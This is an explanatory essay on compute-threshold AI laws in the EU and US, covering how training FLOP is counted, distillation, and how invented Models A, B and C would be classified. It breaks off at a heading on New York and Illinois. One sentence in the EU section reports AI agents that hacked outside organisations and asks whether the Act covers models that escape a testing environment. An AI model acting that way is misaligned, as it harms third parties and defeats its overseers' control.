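# Compute-threshold AI laws and the exemption of small capable models

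## Training compute, distillation and why laws draw a line between models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators use it as a cutoff. Developers of models above the cutoff have legal duties, such as assessing dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, most of which don't apply to models below it. The cutoff is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). However, some highly capable models fall below these cutoffs.

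Lawmakers want to separate a few models from the rest because the dangers that worry them most come, so far, from the most capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Spam filters do not raise this concern, and requiring every university laboratory to test for it would cost a great deal and find little. Nobody can measure the danger of a model before it exists, but a developer can estimate its training compute in advance and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, so laws use it as a proxy for capability and therefore for risk. Because compute is an imprecise guide to capability, and capability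 to risk, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Thresholds for training compute are always set as a total number of FLOP, not in FLOP/s (operations per second), the measure of speed that chip makers use to advertise their products. The law journal article likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the reading on the speedometer.

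A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or about 2N for a model with N parameters. This forward pass is all that happens when a finished model answers a question. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each weight so that the prediction improves. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, explains, the computer must calculate corrections for the inputs to each layer as well as for the weights. Two plus four gives 6N operations per token, and over D tokens of training:

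C ≈ 6ND

The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is still the usual convention. D counts every token the model processes in training, so text used twice counts twice. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models N is the number of those active parameters. A developer's headline figure is often the larger total.

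The 6ND formula is a convention and can be far off, so a developer whose estimate lands near a cutoff cannot rely on it alone. It leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. From the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted computation for a model of standard shape, as a fraction of 6ND, is the length of the training passages in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside it). For a width of 12,288, passages of 8,192 tokens add less than 6% to 6ND. Passages of 131,072 tokens add almost 90%, unless the developer uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The formula also fails for looped models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times, because the number of operations no longer follows from the number of parameters. *Truncate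 or Not?* (2026) includes runs with 16 forward loops and 4 backward ones, in which the looped block takes as much computation as 24 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary block.

Running a finished model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and this inference compute does not count towards a training threshold. Training the model on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

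### From raw text to a finished model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Its prediction error is called the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of models and found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. That regularity is the main technical reason for treating compute as a sign of ability. Ability improves less smoothly with compute. According to the law journal article, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP.

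Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A developer might use radiology images to make a general model better at reading scans, or sample conversations to make it follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things Anthropic's models learn at this stage, and points out that pretraining loss does not measure any of them. The model has to generate its answers, at 2N operations per token, before it can learn from them, so 6ND alone understates the compute required.

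Pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to a 2025 post by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Because of reinforcement learning, two models trained with the same total compute can now differ a good deal in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between training stages. The post cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a school mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

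### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer runs one model, the teacher, on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains another, usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

The student gains because the teacher's output holds more information than a bare correct answer. Take a picture with the label "cat". Ordinary training gives the student that one word. A teacher might assign probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, in an example from *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), and those numbers also show which animals resemble this cat and by how much. Hinton and colleagues call them soft targets. Often the teacher is so confident that the small probabilities almost vanish, so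 they flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, T. If z_i is the teacher's raw score for answer i, the probability becomes

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 the four numbers above stay the same. At T = 2 they become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, so the student can learn more from the wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues report that a student trained on soft targets can often use much less data than its teacher needed.

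In their experiments on a standard test of reading handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted one number in the smaller network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the large network's soft targets for other digits.

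The method works for language models because predicting the next token is also a choice among many possible answers. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities if the developer has access to them, or otherwise from the teacher's text alone, which anyone who can query the teacher can collect. Developers of smaller open models now routinely sample step-by-step reasoning from a leading model and fine-tune on it, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. That result depended on a base model that had already learned a great deal in pretraining.

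In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses this method in its experiments. Whether the teacher generates the text or only scores it, running the teacher takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the teacher's parameter count, which is larger than the student's.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the student. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. But the 3% covers only the student's own training. It excludes the upstream compute, which was used to train the teacher and to run it to produce the targets. Distillation also needs a teacher that already exists, so it can spread abilities to other models but, as the *International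 AI Safety Report* observes, cannot directly push the most advanced abilities further.

### Three invented models

From here on, the worked examples use three invented models, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Model A is a large teacher. Model B is a student that its developer distilled from A, and it keeps much of A's ability. Model C, which a large company trained efficiently and without a teacher, is as capable as earlier models that needed more compute.

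| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Direct compute (6ND) | Running cost per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, teacher | 4×10^11 | 8×10^13 | 1.92×10^26 FLOP | 8×10^11 FLOP |
| B, student of A | 2×10^10 | 10^13 | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 4×10^10 FLOP |
| C, efficient model | 10^11 | 10^14 | 6×10^25 FLOP | 2×10^11 FLOP |

Model A's training compute is 6 × (4×10^11) × (8×10^13), or about 1.9×10^26 FLOP. Fifty thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 44 days to complete the training. This size is realistic, since the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. "Direct compute" means the operations in a model's own training, so Model B's figure excludes the work that went into Model A.

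Model A's training compute is above both the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26. Model B's is below both, at 1/160 of its teacher's total. Model C's is between the two, at six times the European threshold and 60% of the American one.

A model can be called "small" because it has few parameters, which makes it cheap to run and may let it fit on a single machine, or because it took little compute to train. Drafters need to distinguish the two senses, as the table shows, because compute thresholds depend only on the training total. A model the size of B, trained on 10^15 tokens, would reach 1.2×10^26 FLOP and exceed both cutoffs, while one the size of A, trained on only 10^12 tokens, would reach 2.4×10^24 and exceed neither. Developers do trade parameters for training text. C has a quarter of A's parameters but was trained on more text, and it takes a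 quarter as much compute to generate each token.

### Two routes below a cutoff

Models B and C fall below a compute threshold for different reasons. B gets its ability from a larger model whose training used 1.9×10^26 operations, and B's developer obtained much of the benefit with under 1% of that compute. The same company may have developed both models. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the two smaller ones, as Epoch AI describes. A legislator could therefore try to cover B by adding some or all of the larger model's training compute to B's total, provided that someone can find out what that total is.

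C's developer got more out of each operation through better algorithms, better data or a better design. The law journal article cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, an ability that required Model A's compute would require only Model C's about 15 months later, and the compute required would fall tenfold in two and a half years. The pace may since have increased. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent jump in ability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP.

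A developer can combine the routes by distilling from a teacher and also training the student efficiently. The distinction still matters when drafting a rule, because a remedy for one does little for the other. Counting upstream compute could bring Model B under the law, but Model C has no teacher, so its count would stay at 6×10^25 operations.

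## Deciding whether a model is covered by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks (large language models are an example). A provider is the company or other body that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. At the lower level, providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. At the upper level, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, they must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. Training compute helps determine whether each level applies, with cutoffs of 10^23 FLOP for the lower level and 10^25 FLOP for the upper.

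The Act leaves much of the detail open, including which compute to count. The European Commission gave its own answers in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

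The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The Commission thought it impossible to list those tasks, so it uses training compute as an indication. It considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video.

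The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. Parameter count and training compute correspond only loosely, however. Among the eight models the Commission examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold at 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million exceeded it at 1.3×10^23.

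The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. This second exception matters for distillation, because training a student model with one billion parameters on 10^13 tokens takes only 6×10^22 FLOP. If the student learned to perform a wide range of tasks from its teacher, its provider would still have the basic duties.

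The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A model reaches the market when customers in the EU can first download it or use it through an app, a chatbot or a programming interface. The Commission also counts a model as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. This might cover a company that kept a large teacher model in house and sold only the student, since it could not have made the student without the teacher, but the guidelines do not discuss this example. It is already unclear how far the Act applies to unreleased models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is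 unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

### The duties at each level

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, released as open source | With systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
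| Public summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, Article 52(1) | No | No | Yes, if above 10^25 FLOP |
| Evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | No | No | Yes |

Providers in the last column must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Following an official technical standard would give them a stronger legal position, because they would then be presumed to comply (a "presumption of conformity"). But as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet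 asked the standards bodies to write one for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a company to get a separate licence once it has more than a certain number of users. The licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as a closed one. Below that threshold, the provider of an open model distilled from a leading one may only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

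### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities under Article 51(2) if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that its model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, including after release, because further training adds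 to it.

### Which compute counts

For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative compute, and its general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how it applies that rule.

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
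| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
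| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If another model generates the training data, the compute used to generate it counts toward the threshold unless the data is public, but the compute used to train that other model does not. Text the developer discards also counts, because the developer needed it to find the good examples. If the other model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the developer must count the compute for all 100.

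The exception for public data is open to abuse. The Commission included it because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. But the wording does not exclude public data that the developer generated itself. Two companies could train identical student models on identical text and report different compute totals because one of them had published the text before training.

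A student's initial weights can affect the compute count even more. A developer who starts with the teacher's weights, or merges them into the student, has to include the teacher's training compute, but one who starts with random weights and trains on the teacher's outputs does not. For a student of Model A, including that compute would add 1.9×10^26 FLOP.

The guidelines do not mention on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores text that the student has written. The general rule seems to include the compute used for scoring, because the student learns from the scores and the exemption for teachers covers only their training.

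Providers may use any method of estimation if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was slightly above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission describes two methods. In the first, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use. For example, 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second and 50% use come to about 6.6×10^23 FLOP. In the second, the provider works out the number of operations from the model's design. For some large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts the 6ND formula. Developers often use lower-precision numbers to save time, but the Commission counts those operations in full.

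### Contesting the presumption

Article 52(2) lets the provider of a model above the cutoff argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the provider would support with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, architecture, data and training methods.

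The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. This standard rises as the leading models improve, so a level of ability that was high-impact in 2025 may not count as high-impact later. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, which makes the provider's argument harder to make for larger models. Safeguards do not help that argument, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks and the provider has to keep managing them.

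The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and it can still designate the model later.

### Designation below the cutoff

The Commission can also bring in a model that the compute rule misses. Under Article 51(1)(b), it may designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

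- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
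- the number of registered end-users

The Annex sets no minimum for any of these criteria and does not rank them. A distilled model with few parameters and little training compute could therefore qualify on its test results and popularity. How well this works as a capability-based trigger depends on how the Commission measures capability.

The upper-level duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. It can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model above the cutoff if the provider failed to notify it. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

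As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a provider or lawyer who needs a definite answer should check that list. The Commission has separately designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which covers online services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That designation does not affect how the AI Act classifies the models behind ChatGPT.

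### Models that another company has modified

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, and the modification has to use more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

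Often the company does not know how much compute went into training the original model. If it also cannot estimate the figure, it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | One-third rule, if the original's compute is known | Fallback, if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4×10^25 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
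| B | 4×10^23 FLOP | 3.3×10^22 FLOP |
| C | 2×10^25 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |

The fallback can be much stricter than the one-third line. Suppose a company fine-tunes Model A with 5×10^24 FLOP. If A's developer has disclosed its training compute, the company's compute is far below one-third of that figure, and the company does not become a provider. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the company's compute exceeds the fallback value, and the company becomes a provider. It must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that a modified version of a model like A also has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a modified version of Model B would have only the basic duties, and its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would need to cover only the modification.

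In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were large enough to meet the one-third criterion. The rule probably does not apply to a company that trains a new student model on the outputs of another company's model, since this changes none of the teacher model's weights. The company is instead the provider of the student model.

### Classifying Models A, B and C

All three invented models generate text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so all three are general-purpose models and their providers have at least the basic duties.

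Model A was trained with 1.9×10^26 FLOP, 19 times the upper cutoff. If it is also among the most capable models available, its provider has no realistic way to rebut the presumption.

Model C, at 6×10^25 FLOP, is also above the cutoff, so efficient training does not exempt it in the EU. Its provider must notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties, but has a better chance of rebutting successfully. If newer models are well ahead of C, benchmark results could show that, though the Commission would weigh those results against C's training compute, which is six times the cutoff.

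Training Model B directly used 1.2×10^24 FLOP. If Model A generated all of B's training text and the developer discarded none of it, B's count rises to about 9.2×10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. A moderate amount of discarded text would put it over. The compute used to train A doesn't count. If B stays under the threshold, its provider has the basic duties, or only two of them if it releases B as open source. The systemic-risk duties would then apply only if the Commission designates B.

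Article 51(1)(a) applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute cutoff only creates a presumption that a model has them. If B matched the most advanced models, it would meet the condition without a designation, but its provider would not have to notify the Commission. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, the guidelines require notification only when a model exceeds the compute cutoff or is a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. B also keeps only part of A's ability, so it probably wouldn't have high-impact capabilities.

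The other complication arises if the same company made both models. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the life of that same model, and it mentions distillation as one technique that makes it hard to say where a model begins and ends. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. On a strict reading, B could then count as a version of A and be subject to the same duties. But the company trained B on 10^13 tokens, which looks like a large pretraining run of its own. Treating B as a new model seems more natural if it started from random weights, and treating it as a version of A seems more natural if it started from A's weights, but the guidelines do not settle the question. A company in this position should raise it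 with the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

### Amendments and enforcement in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the articles that decide these classifications unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none between them, and it does not alter Annex XIII. It also keeps the Commission's power to adjust the cutoff. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They delay rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain products with AI in them, until December 2027 or August 2028, but give providers of general-purpose models no extra time.

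The duties for those providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

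In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The missing checks matter for a model like B because its provider may arrive at a figure just below 10^25 FLOP. To show that the figure was wrong, the Commission would need records of how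 much text the teacher generated and how much of it the developer threw away.

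## Deciding whether a model is covered by American federal orders and state laws

In the United States, the main duties that depend on training compute come from state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper cutoff. The federal government used the same figure for about fifteen months, until January 2025. It now has a voluntary scheme that selects models by their cyber capabilities.

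### Federal orders

President Biden set the first American compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, so to reach private companies he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. Each company had to describe its training plans, state who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

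The order left the technical definition to the department and set interim thresholds. A company had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. One reason to set a lower threshold for biology is that a model that designs proteins or viruses could help someone make a weapon despite being far smaller than a leading language model. None of the three state laws has a separate threshold for biology. They apply only to models with broad training data and general output, so a model trained only on viral genomes would probably fall outside them regardless of how much compute its training used.

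President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Some sources attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, an order on AI that Trump signed three days later, but it describes Biden's order as already revoked and requires officials to review what agencies had done under it.

Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by what it can do. Section 3 gives several departments, acting partly through the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments then decide what level of ability makes a model "covered". Model B, the student in the invented examples, could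 reach that level if it kept enough of its teacher's skill at breaking into computer systems. Unlike with a compute cutoff, its developer could not use a published number to work out in advance whether the model would be covered.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the scheme a de facto licensing system. He reports that the administration had not published the framework as of mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covers. On 29 September the White House also unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice president said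 that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. A lawyer who has to rule out a federal compute cutoff should also check that order and the accord.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Before its current law, California's legislature tried a much stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June version, which covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The committee described such models as "not yet known to exist". An early draft also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute cutoff.

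SB 1047 had a second cutoff, of 3×10^25 operations, that determined who was responsible for a fine-tuned version of a covered model. A company that fine-tuned with less compute had made a derivative, and the original developer's safety plan had to address the risks of derivatives. A company that used more became the developer of a new covered model. The bill's final text added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs did not fit either category, because it is not a copy or a fine-tuned version of the teacher. The bill would not have covered Model B.

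The cost test would have exempted larger and larger models as computing became cheaper. Training Model A takes about 53 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. The bill would have covered Model A at $2 per chip-hour, when training costs $107 million, but not at $1.50, when it costs $80 million.

The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan before training and to be able to shut the models down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model, so the operators, as well as the developer, would have had some idea of the compute involved.

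Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics similarly argued that if officials could not add other measures to the threshold, the bill might come to cover routine development and miss small models that had gained dangerous abilities through efficient training. The June version let a new state body change the compute figures from 2027, but required that body to keep using compute as a measure.

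Newsom is right that a compute cutoff misses small models that are capable, but a law without a cutoff would not necessarily protect people better. New dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in large models, which a law with a cutoff still covers. His stronger point is that people may assume a model is safe because the law does not cover it. He agreed that California should regulate AI before a catastrophe, and did not propose a different cutoff.

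### Who SB 53 covers

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 cutoff but no cost test and much lighter duties. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took over 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

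The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the definition does not list what to exclude, prescribe an estimation method or allow a margin of error.

The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least as much compute as the definition of a frontier model specifies. A company that begins a training run the size of Model A's is therefore a frontier developer from the first day.

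The same wording seems to protect companies that adapt someone else's model. If a company fine-tunes Model A with 5×10^24 operations, the counting rule gives the modified model a total of about 2×10^26, so it is a frontier model. But the company used only a fortieth of that total and is probably not a frontier developer. Model C took 6×10^25 operations to train. If a second company added 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1×10^26, making the result a frontier model. Neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so on a literal reading nobody would have any duties for the model.

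Every frontier developer has a few basic duties:

- When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report, which covers matters such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.
- It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
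- It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency reports. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

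SB 53's revenue test measures a developer's income, while SB 1047's cost test measured spending on training. A start-up with rich investors could spend $107 million on training Model A and have almost no revenue. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full, but under SB 53 it has only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

### A deliberate exemption

California's legislators knew that the law would leave out some capable models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. One change was "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold." Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million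 to $1 million. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year.

The same analysis acknowledges that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less compute to build a model that can cause a catastrophe. It also quotes the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. The group advised against relying on a single threshold and pointed to the EU's list of other criteria. SB 53 has no such list, and no California official can designate a model below the cutoff as covered.

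The legislature also acknowledged this gap in the law's findings. It aimed to warn the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. For now, the Act encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the cutoff.

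The findings' assumption that a model below 10^26 operations is behind the frontier was already doubtful in 2025. The committee's analysis includes DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model. But by DeepSeek's published figures, the underlying model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the cutoff. Most of the Claude models of 2026 also fell below the cutoff, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

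The wish to spare small companies doesn't explain the exemption very well either, because the revenue test already spares them most of the duties. The compute cutoff adds an exemption for the efficient models of large companies, which can afford to write a risk assessment. One argument for the cutoff is that it saves a large company from producing a report for each of the dozens of minor models it may release in a year, but this argument is weaker for a model like C.

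### New York and Illinois

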